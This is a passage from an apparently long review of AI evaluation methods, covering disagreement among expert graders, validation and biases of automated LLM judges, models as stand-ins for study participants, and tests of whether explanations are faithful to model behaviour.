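| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
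| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Grades differed from the group's average by 0.60 points on responses about suicide, the same as for hallucinations, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small for a five-point scale. The pattern is more striking among the ten responses with the widest disagreement, seven of which concerned suicide or self-harm.

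In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different ideas of good care. Psychiatrist A first considered whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold response would make them close the chat. C emphasised cultural background and wanted the AI to be explicit about its limits.

These differences were clearest in the grades for boundaries. C gave a high grade only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4.

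Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better measurement would not resolve it. This seems too strong for boundaries, because their rubric combined two questions. A grade of 2 meant that the response had no disclaimer and also strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans, so a response that had no disclaimer but avoided both fit only half the description. Two yes-or-no questions would probably have produced more agreement about what the responses contained, leaving the psychiatrists to disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

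C apparently considered the responses less harmful than the other two graders did, since C gave high harm grades and a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues interpret those grades as a sign that C saw the most danger, so their account of C's outlook has a problem too.

ICCs can also be low because the responses are similar in quality. If most are fairly good, even small differences between graders make up a large part of the total variation. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports a case in which experts were within one point of each other 94 per cent of the time but had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.24. This may explain some of the other low figures, but not the gap of 1.7 points on boundaries.

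Poor agreement also occurs outside psychiatry. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians reached an ICC of 0.272, about the same as the psychiatrists' overall 0.269. Physicians agreed more when they only had to decide whether an answer was correct, with an average kappa of 0.61 in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). Agreement seems to depend heavily on how much the question leaves to the grader's judgement.

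### What a panel of three can show

Grades from three psychiatrists are enough to refute the assumption that any qualified psychiatrist would give roughly the same grades. The average grade for boundaries would have been 3.8 if the researchers had hired only psychiatrist A, and 2.1 if they had hired only C. A developer with only one of these averages could not have known that another psychiatrist would grade so differently.

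Three people are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists, especially since all three trained in the United States. Only one person held each outlook, so the study cannot separate the effects of a clinical philosophy from those of one person's habits. The graders were interviewed after they had finished grading, so they may have thought of some of their reasons only afterwards.

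The psychiatrists also graded each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have repeated their own grades. The same is true of HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline condition, only 53 per cent of the time. If graders of AI systems are similarly inconsistent, some disagreements that look like differences of philosophy are just chance.

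Physicians in HealthBench, like the psychiatrists, seem to have applied particular criteria in their own way, as A and C did with boundaries. Only 2.4 per cent of HealthBench's variance came from the physician, but that figure covers only general strictness. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician treating each criterion differently, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half. This suggests that about 8 per cent of the variance comes from physicians' different ways of applying particular criteria.

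### Which remedy suits which disagreement

More precise criteria can help when graders interpret the same words differently. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes, then discuss the ones they disagreed on. The specialists found that the standard definitions left the boundaries between grades unclear, and many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. But this doesn't always work. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts checked medical claims against published evidence, and their agreement remained low after several rounds of improvements to the task.

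People who write test cases can add context, such as the patient's age, illnesses and medicines, so that graders do not have to guess. These details would spoil a test of whether the system asks for missing information, so for that test the evaluator can leave them out and add a criterion that rewards asking.

Adjudication suits developers who need a single answer to a factual question. Before the retina specialists discussed their grades, their majority vote missed 11.9 per cent of the cases they later agreed were moderate or worse. Some disagreements arose because dust or marks on the lens looked like disease, which a colleague could point out. The study used the final consensus as its standard, so it shows that discussion changed the verdicts but does not independently prove that the new ones were right.

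An adjudicator can also identify which disagreements matter. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, had pairs of oncologists answer questions about patients' records, and a senior haematologist reviewed the disagreements. Of the 143 disputed answers that the researchers kept, 56 were equivalent, 52 differed in clinically unimportant ways and 12 differed in clinically significant ways.

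Adjudicators can also disagree with each other. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical experts review passages of chatbot text that might contain factual errors. The experts confirmed many errors that earlier annotators had missed. When two experts reviewed the same passage, they agreed 81 per cent of the time, but this was hardly more than chance because they judged most of the passages to be wrong (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05). Cecil and Freedman recommend treating an adjudicator's verdict as another perspective rather than the final truth.

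Larger panels suit evaluators whose graders make random errors. If one grader's reliability is ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing, uses this formula to choose enough raters for a reliability of 0.75. By the same standard, the psychiatrist study would have needed 8 graders for active listening and 32 for boundaries. The formula also helps when comparing studies that used different numbers of graders. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.75 to 0.94 for the average of five experts, which correspond to about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert.

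The average grade from 32 psychiatrists would be stable but could still be misleading. If half gave a response a 4 for boundaries and half gave it a 2, the average would be 3, a grade none of them gave. Reporting the spread is useful to hospitals, regulators and others who must choose between standards. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their approach before grading and that evaluators report the grades for each approach. A crisis line could then give more weight to the approach that fits its work. The developer of a general chatbot has a harder choice, because any given user may be in danger or merely curious.

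### Error to remove or information to keep?

People who want to remove disagreement argue that a system's score shouldn't depend on who happened to grade it. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made a general case against such variation in their 2021 book *Noise*, which Borgohain and Mariathas use as their framework. Developers also have to decide what their systems will do, such as whether a chatbot includes a disclaimer.

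Others argue that removing disagreement throws away information. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces this view to Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who argued that annotators often disagree because the material is ambiguous. Later, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski asked people whether one sentence follows from another and found that disagreement persisted even as they collected more judgements. Jafari and colleagues add that averaging is itself a policy choice, because it creates a standard that no psychiatrist chose. They also doubt that adjudication would help, since it assumes there is a correct answer to discover, and psychiatrist B said there is no objective test for a good response.

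Disagreement between expert graders can be partly noise and partly signal, and the balance varies from task to task. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) points out that some variation comes from annotators misunderstanding the material, and there is little reason to preserve that kind. But *From Ground Truth to Measurement* found that certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed, which random mistakes would not produce. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) avoids classifying disagreement as either signal or noise in advance, which seems the best starting point.

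To measure how consistent each expert is, evaluators can ask them to grade some of the same cases again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier grades. Evaluators can also show experts each other's reasons. If an expert changes a grade after noticing a drug interaction they had missed, the first grade was a mistake. If two experts accept the same facts and still disagree, they probably hold different standards.

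A consistently held standard can still rest on a false belief. A's and C's views on disclaimers depend partly on whether disclaimers keep people from relying too much on a chatbot or drive them away. Researchers could study this by following users over time, which would provide the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise. Even with the results, whoever deploys the system would have to decide how to weigh the harm to someone who relies too much on a chatbot against the harm to someone who leaves without help, and an average grade would hide that decision.

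## Automated judges fitted to expert judgement

Expert grading like GDPval's takes too long for a developer who wants to test a new model version every week. Many evaluators therefore use an automated judge, a language model that receives an output and some criteria and returns a grade, ranking or verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the popularity of these judges to four assumptions: that they can stand in for people, evaluate well and handle any volume of work, and that they are cheap.

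*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that, in early results, strong models agreed with people's preferences on general chat over 80 per cent of the time. But far fewer people can tell whether a legal argument is sound than can say which of two chat replies they prefer. For specialist work, an evaluator therefore has to fit the automated judge to experts' judgements and then check that it grades as they do.

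### From interviews to a gold set

Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges, published a detailed account of its method in October 2026. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI answers about news and politics.

The company starts with interviews and has spent several hundred hours on them across several fields. The interviewers use a version of cognitive task analysis. They show senior practitioners real AI outputs and ask what they noticed, what they compared each output with and what would have changed their verdict. Experts from different professions tended to work in the same order. They decided what kind of response the question needed, checked how the AI had handled the question's assumptions, looked for signs of quality specific to their field, and only then judged the response as a whole.

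A small in-house group turns the transcripts into written standards, which it revises until outside experts can apply them consistently. For news, one standard classifies each source an answer cites as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. Another flags outlets under state control, such as RT and Xinhua, but not publicly funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. The experts devised a formula that combines the two into a score from 0 to 100.

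The standard for neutrality is a flowchart, because what counts as neutral depends on the question. If a user asks for the case for one side, a one-sided answer passes and a refusal fails. If the question contains a false premise, the answer has to correct it without overcorrecting.

Other experts, such as scholars and journalists who have spent decades on one subject, then use the standards to label AI outputs independently, and their labels form the gold set. A senior expert settles disagreements, but where reasonable experts differ deeply, a larger group discusses the case and votes if necessary. Lasting disagreement can also mean that a standard is unclear, so the team rewrites standards until the experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, reaches at least 0.67. After that, the standards stay fixed so that engineers can't raise the judge's agreement with the experts by redefining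 the labels.

### Building and testing the judge

Goldfarb and colleagues make each judge as simple as its task allows. Classifying a source may take a single request to a language model, whereas checking facts requires extracting every claim and looking for evidence on each. Ordinary code adds up scores and applies fixed rules, because a language model might drop or distort results.

Engineers run the judge on one part of the gold set, find the standard with the lowest agreement, change the judge and run it again. After each change, a person reads the record of the judge's steps before looking at the scores. The engineers stop when agreement no longer improves or when it matches the agreement between experts. They then test the judge on held-out items.

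| Standard | Held-out items | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge against final expert labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 146 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 147 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 159 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean of responses that failed on neutrality | 99 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that their judges reproduce expert consensus about as well as experts agree with each other. The table cannot show this, because its last two columns use different measures. Unlike alpha, F1 does not correct for chance, and these F1 figures also give common categories more weight. If one source in ten were state-controlled, a judge that never labelled a source state-controlled would still have a weighted F1 of 0.85, while its alpha would be slightly below zero. The real judge did far better, with an F1 of 0.95 when both categories count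 equally. But a fair comparison needs the judge's alpha on the held-out items, which the paper does not give.

The panels are also small. Two experts labelled each item, and a third settled disagreements. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have produced materially different labels. They keep their test sets private so that AI developers cannot tune models to them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the results. They also argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own products, but the same reasoning applies to a company that validates its own judges.

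### Did the experts make the difference?

To measure how much the expert input helped, Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build judges of source quality from a short description of the task. The agents had example questions, answers and citations, but not the experts' standards or any gold labels, and they could revise their work only once. Each created its own five-point scale. The table compares their judges with the fitted judge, which also used Claude Code. A rank correlation of 1 means that a judge's ranking matches the experts', and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

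| Agreement with experts | Fitted judge | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of sources (rank correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detection of bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Order of whole responses (rank correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in a response's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The gap in detecting bad sources is very large, but part of it comes from the definition of a bad source. A source counted as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence. An agent that accepted a manufacturer's website as a source for its prices could therefore lose marks under a rule it was never given.

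The fitted judge also had two advantages, the written standards and the repeated tuning against labels. Giving one agent only the standards and another only the labels would show which matters, and Goldfarb and colleagues plan experiments of this kind. So far they have shown that a judge fitted to experts beats an agent that has to guess what the experts want. Testing their stronger claim, that prompt engineering cannot close the gap, would require giving the agents more than one revision.

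The correlation of 0.37 for whole responses deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because developers usually want to know which answers are well sourced. It may be low partly because most responses have similar average scores, which would make their order hard to recover. Still, averaging often raises a judge's correlation with people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations between automated judges and people of 0.14 to 0.60 on single responses, and substantially higher ones for each model's average. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank models but too unreliable to grade one answer, or good at classifying sources but poor at ranking the responses that cite them. Evaluators should test a judge on the kind of score they intend to use.

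### GDPval's automated grader

A common test is whether a judge agrees with experts about as much as experts agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a strong correlation with human scores, then a kappa within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.80. The judges in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) met a similar standard. For instance, the judge's kappa was 0.77 on whether a model had merely memorised a law, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

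GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, falls a little short of this. It agreed with the professionals 66 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues record each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on a comparison is then

1 − |expert's verdict − automated verdict|

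so a tie counts as half right against a win or a loss. If a fifth of the experts' verdicts were ties, a grader that always answered "tie" would score 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60 per cent. Against that baseline, the difference between 66 and 71 is not small.

The grader also agreed less with experts when it assessed work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own responses. The grader is therefore least dependable for comparing OpenAI's best models with everyone else's, which is probably the comparison OpenAI cares about most. The agreement figures exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, such as tasks that require internet access or programming languages other than Python.

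### The Polish appeal chamber examination

A much larger gap appeared when a model graded legal writing. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its entrance examination requires candidates to write a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models sit the 2025 examination: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. The official examining committee graded the judgments. The researchers then had GPT-4o grade the same judgments, using criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

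| Committee's points / GPT-4o's points | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (out of 30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (out of 30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style (out of 10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (out of 100, pass mark 50) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee failed all three models, but GPT-4o would have passed them all comfortably. Its scores were also much closer together. The committee put Bielik 29 points behind GPT-4.1, partly because the judgment Bielik wrote contained almost no legal reasoning, while GPT-4o put it 3 points behind.

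GPT-4o came closest to the committee on the language of the two larger models. Their judgments were so polished that the committee initially thought them legally sound. On closer reading, it found that Claude had cited nonexistent provisions and that GPT-4.1 had raised a problem absent from the case.

The study covered only three judgments and one committee, and newer models may well do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The researchers also did not fit GPT-4o to any judgments that the committee had already graded. But the study does show that an official list of criteria is not enough to make a model grade like the people who wrote it. The criterion "Uses applicable law", for example, is hard to apply because it does not specify which provisions matter in a particular dispute, which an experienced member of the chamber would know.

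### Can a judge notice wrong reasons behind a right answer?

Grading explanations is even harder when the answer is correct. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) identifies this as the critical case because sound reasoning usually accompanies a correct answer, so a judge that infers one from the other will usually be right.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models on their own writing. They asked each model for a correct answer with a wrong explanation, written as if it were sound. In a separate prompt, they asked the same model whether the answer was right and the explanation wrong. On average, the models answered yes 79 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so every time, and GPT-5 did so 47 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers requested an incomplete explanation instead of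 a wrong one, the average fell to 46 per cent.

These figures measure a model's self-consistency. Some of the "no" verdicts may have been correct, because an attempt to leave out a key step can still produce an adequate explanation. But the second prompt names the flaw to look for, which an ordinary grading prompt does not. In the engineering study described earlier, automated judges missed most of the misstated rules planted by researchers.

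Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher self-consistency were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The pattern appeared between models but not between topics within one model, so it is based on few independent comparisons. It still gives evaluators a reason not to treat self-consistency as evidence that a model will be a reliable judge.

Results are better when the flaw is specific and the judge is told what to look for. In *Solver to System* (2026), a judge assessed whether models that had correctly rejected faulty programs for solving physics equations had found the real fault. An expert who audited 20 of these cases without seeing the judge's grades broadly agreed with it, although the judge reported incorrect claims in six of one model's ten explanations and the expert in only four. Unpredictable errors are harder to judge. In *RealMath-Eval*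 (2026), judges marked real students' mathematics, and every judge differed from the human mark by two points or more in at least 26 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 41 per cent. An analysis of Gemini 3 Pro's misjudgements suggests that it credited roughly correct work where human markers demanded rigour.

### Shared mistakes, style and unstable verdicts

One might hope to cancel out such errors by using several judges. This works only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how often nine models erred on the same items and finds an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The number of independent votes that *k* equally correlated judges are worth is

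k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

where *r* is the correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. No vote among the nine could have corrected those 51.

Agreement between judges is also misleading when they share mistakes. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models' ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings, and both models were too generous. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports the same pattern for three judges of legal reasoning. Generosity may be a common fault. The best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026) made 60 to 65 per cent of their errors by accepting a wrong answer.

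Judges can also respond to features that have little to do with quality. Karp and colleagues cite surveys finding that judges favour wordy answers, give too much weight to the order of answers, and change their scores when the prompt changes. Grading each answer in a separate prompt removes the effect of order, and a length penalty like HealthBench Professional's can offset the preference for wordy answers. A preference for fluent, professional prose is harder to remove, because good experts often write that way too.

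Sometimes a judge applies a different criterion from the one in its instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues describe research in which models substituted their own interpretation of a criterion or mixed up separate ones, such as fluency and relevance. Prompt designers can also cause this mismatch. In SummEval, a collection of graded news summaries that is a standard test for judges, human graders rated five summaries side by side for fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies gave judges different definitions of fluency, or none, and used scales from 1 to 3 or up to 100, but still compared the results with the original human ratings.

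An automated judge may give different verdicts on the same input. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of their tests five times each with identical settings, and on average 92 per cent of the runs gave the most common result. That is fairly stable for an average over hundreds of outputs, but the variation could decide whether a single answer passes. Repeating the judgement and taking the majority reduces this kind of error, but doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

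### Why average agreement is not enough

Suppose two experts each accept or reject 100 medical answers. Five answers contain a dangerous error, and both experts reject all five. They disagree about ten borderline answers and agree on the other 85, so their agreement rate is 90 per cent.

An automated judge accepts all five dangerous answers, sides with each expert on five of the borderline ones, and matches both experts on the remaining 85. It therefore also agrees with each expert 90 per cent of the time. By the usual test it is as good as another expert, but half of its disagreements with each expert are plain mistakes about dangerous answers, whereas the experts differed from each other on answers where reasonable people could disagree.

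To catch this, evaluators can look separately at the cases on which all experts agreed, and add enough known serious errors to measure how many the judge misses. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends treating the judge as one more rater and comparing it with each person, not only with a pooled label. It also warns against reading too much into the disputed cases, because choosing items on which people disagreed lowers the measured human agreement, so even a human put in the judge's place can appear to outperform the panel.

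An automated judge that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other is not necessarily better than they are. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge that compared research reports matched individual experts 68 per cent of the time, while the experts matched each other 58 per cent of the time. A judge whose verdicts tend to match the majority view will score higher in this way even if the majority is wrong. The comparison also covered only ten pairs of reports, and the margin of error for the judge's figure (54 to 80 per cent) includes the experts' 58 per cent.

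The choice of measure can also change how well a judge appears to perform. In *RECITE* (2026), GPT-4o graded rewritten eligibility criteria on a five-point scale and reached a kappa of 0.69 with experts, well within the human range. That version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. When the grades were reduced to yes or no, kappa fell to 0.29. An evaluator deciding which outputs to release should give more weight to the yes-or-no figure.

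The choice of human raters can matter even more. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with both sets of human ratings for SummEval's 1,600 summaries. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random, but the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. The two groups apparently valued different things. Saying that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little without specifying which humans. For the same reason, a judge fitted to Forum AI's panel could disagree with another panel.

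### Models as stand-ins for study participants

Researchers have also begun to use models in place of human participants in experiments on explanations. These stand-ins have to respond to an explanation as a person would, for example by learning from it or following its advice, whereas a judge only has to grade it. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) tested 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on versions of five earlier studies with people. For four of the studies, it compared how models and people ranked different kinds of explanation. For the fifth, which was about loans, it checked whether both were less willing to follow more demanding advice.

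| What the explanations were for | Average rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Persuading people to watch a film | 0.76 |
| Teaching people to predict outcomes | 0.71 |
| Helping people decide when to rely on an AI system | 0.67 |
| Helping health care professionals improve a model | 0.57 |
| Advising rejected loan applicants what to change | 0.51 |

Kenny and colleagues compare rankings because a model can score every explanation too high or too low and still rank them correctly. The model will always rank two explanations correctly if its errors on them differ by less than the gap between them in the human results. That gap can be small, as in the teaching study, where people scored 63.6 per cent with counterfactual explanations, 61.4 per cent with causal ones and 59.0 per cent with neither.

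The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching the human ranking exactly, and a one in two chance of a correlation of at least 0.5. Nearly all of the 14 models had positive correlations in these studies, which would be very unlikely if each had ranked the conditions randomly and independently. But models tend to make the same mistakes, so they may also arrive at the same correct rankings by chance.

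Two recent Claude models failed on the model-improvement task, with a correlation of −0.5. The human differences on this task were small, and the models had trouble using feedback from earlier attempts. In a second version of the reliance study, which involved classifying text, the models did so well unaided that explanations could do little to improve their performance. This is a serious limitation for research on expert users, because testing an explanation on a model that can already answer correctly doesn't reveal whether it would help a person who can't.

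Several of the tests also differed from the originals. The teaching task used invented data with anonymous labels, to keep the models from relying on information about blood alcohol from their training, and the loan task used another dataset because the original materials were unavailable. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 responses per model, a sample that recovered 93 per cent of the comparisons found in the full data. That figure measures how well a small sample reproduces the model's own ranking, which may still differ from people's. The researchers recommend using models to narrow down a list of explanation methods before a study with people, but do not expect models to replace such studies.

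## Testing whether an explanation reflects what the model did

Comparing an explanation with the model's true reason for its output would be the surest way to check whether the explanation is faithful, but researchers seldom know that reason, because a large neural network reaches an output through billions of calculations. Instead, they change the input, the model or the training data and check whether the explanation fits what happens.

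As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, inspecting an explanation is not enough to establish that it reflects what the model did. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a heatmap for a picture that a model has recognised as a bird. If the map highlights the background, the model may have relied on the background, or it may have used the bird and the map may be wrong. If the map highlights the bird, both the model and the map seem sound, but an unfaithful map of a flawed model could look the same.

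Researchers have proposed many tests. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on tests that need no human participants, sorted the tests into 41 groups, and concluded that the field has no agreed standard.

### Deleting the highlighted text

For a rationale, the most direct test is to delete text and see how the model's confidence in its original output changes. Sufficiency measures how much of that confidence remains when the model sees only the rationale. Comprehensiveness measures how much disappears when the model sees everything except the rationale. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, normalise both by the model's confidence on a blank text, because a model may favour one answer before it has read anything:

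normalised sufficiency = (rationale alone − blank text) / (full text − blank text)

normalised comprehensiveness = (full text − text without rationale) / (full text − blank text)

Each term is the model's confidence in its original output, and results outside the range 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence is 0.80 on the rationale alone, 0.60 without the rationale and 0.50 on a blank text. Then

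normalised sufficiency = (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75

normalised comprehensiveness = (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75

The rationale alone provides three-quarters of the confidence that the full text adds, and deleting the rationale removes the same share. A rationale consisting of the whole review would score 1 on both measures, so only rationales of similar length can be compared fairly.

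A model's answer to blank text can inflate a rationale's sufficiency score. Carton and colleagues trained a model to detect personal attacks in online comments, and it answered "no attack" when given blank text. Human annotators had highlighted nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one", yet without normalisation that empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.97.

Rationales marked by people often did badly on these tests. In one abusive comment, annotators marked one insult but missed another. Sufficiency was 1.0, but comprehensiveness was only 0.001, because the model could still classify the comment as abusive from the insult they missed. In another case, the model had to decide whether "A man sits on a couch" contradicts "The man is laying down on the couch", and annotators marked "sits" and "laying". Deleting those two words removed almost all of the model's confidence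 in its prediction (comprehensiveness 0.999), but the model also had almost no confidence when given only those words (sufficiency 0.002).

Carton and colleagues attribute the second result to the model's failure to learn that sitting and lying down conflict. Alternatively, a model trained on sentences may not process two isolated words reliably. The main weakness of deletion tests is that they create inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a change in confidence may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing evidence. This may also help explain why human rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, than for logistic regression or random forests in five of the six datasets, since the simpler models rely less on complete sentences.

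One remedy is to train a model on rationales alone, so that the fragments it is tested on resemble its training data. Carton and colleagues tried this to measure how useful a rationale could be to a model. But the retrained model may base its predictions on different things than the original did, so the result is weak evidence of what the original did.

Changing numbers instead of deleting words causes similar problems. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses only the first of two features and answers yes whenever that feature is above zero. Suppose both features equal 2 in the input being explained. If a test changes the first feature slightly, it stays above zero and the output stays the same, so the feature looks as irrelevant as the second one. Larger changes reveal its importance, but they are more likely to produce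 combinations of values that never occur in the data.

### Randomising the model and planting a cause

Another test changes the model and leaves the input alone. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the saliency maps before and after. A model with random weights has lost what it learned, so a map that reflects its learning should change a lot. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map. Their maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, as an edge detector would, and people can easily mistake such outlines for an explanation. The test is good at exposing these methods, but passing it is weak evidence that a method works, because one that highlighted random patches would also produce a different map each time.

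Researchers can also build a dataset in which they know what determines the label. For example, they might insert a particular word into every positive film review and check whether explanations highlight it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes tests of this kind. An explanation method based on simple gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each word, did reasonably well at recovering most types of planted words. But it ranked at the bottom on most of the usual quality measures, so someone choosing a method by those measures would probably have rejected it.

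Tests with planted causes can mislead because the model may not use the planted cause. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes between the features that determine the label in the data and those that the model uses. If a researcher assigns the label "yes" to every picture that contains a red square, and those pictures are also brighter, the model may learn to rely on brightness instead. An explanation that highlights the square would then pass the test but be unfaithful. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which the planted importance scores disagree with the model's decision boundary.

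In a guide to these tests, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) repeats advice to use only cases where the model is correct and confident. This helps, but a model that had learned to rely on brightness instead of the square would also be correct and confident. A better check is to remove the square without changing the brightness and see whether the output changes. Synthetic pictures make this possible without creating unnatural inputs.

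A related approach tests explanations on models simple enough for researchers to know how they work. For a linear model with two features, Rawal and colleagues show that several common scores depend only on whether an explanation gets the order and sign of the weights right. An explanation therefore gets the same score whether the true weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature hardly matters in one model and matters almost as much as the first in the other. Stefanowski cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which explanation methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights, even though the researchers had focused on high fidelity, meaning that the explanation's simplified model reproduces the original's outputs.

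### Comparing explanations with regions marked by experts

In medical imaging, researchers often compare a saliency map with the region a radiologist has outlined. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show why the result is hard to interpret. They trained a neural network to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays, then tuned one version of it so that its maps would highlight the radiologists' regions and another so that its maps would avoid them. All three versions used the same explanation method, Grad-CAM. The table gives the results for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest. The hit rate is the share of images in which the strongest point on the map falls inside the radiologist's region.

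| Version of the model | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Tuned towards the marked regions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Tuned away from the marked regions | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The last two versions detect the condition equally well, but the hit rate falls from almost perfect to zero. A low hit rate therefore cannot show that Grad-CAM is a bad method, because the model may be using another part of the image. The experiment also does not show how much the tuning changed how the model reads X-rays and how much it changed only the maps.

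DFKI treats comparisons with human markings as tests of plausibility. They can help find models that rely on something an expert would consider irrelevant, but only if another test has shown that the explanation is faithful. Faithful rationales can still fail expert review, as they did in a human rights case study.

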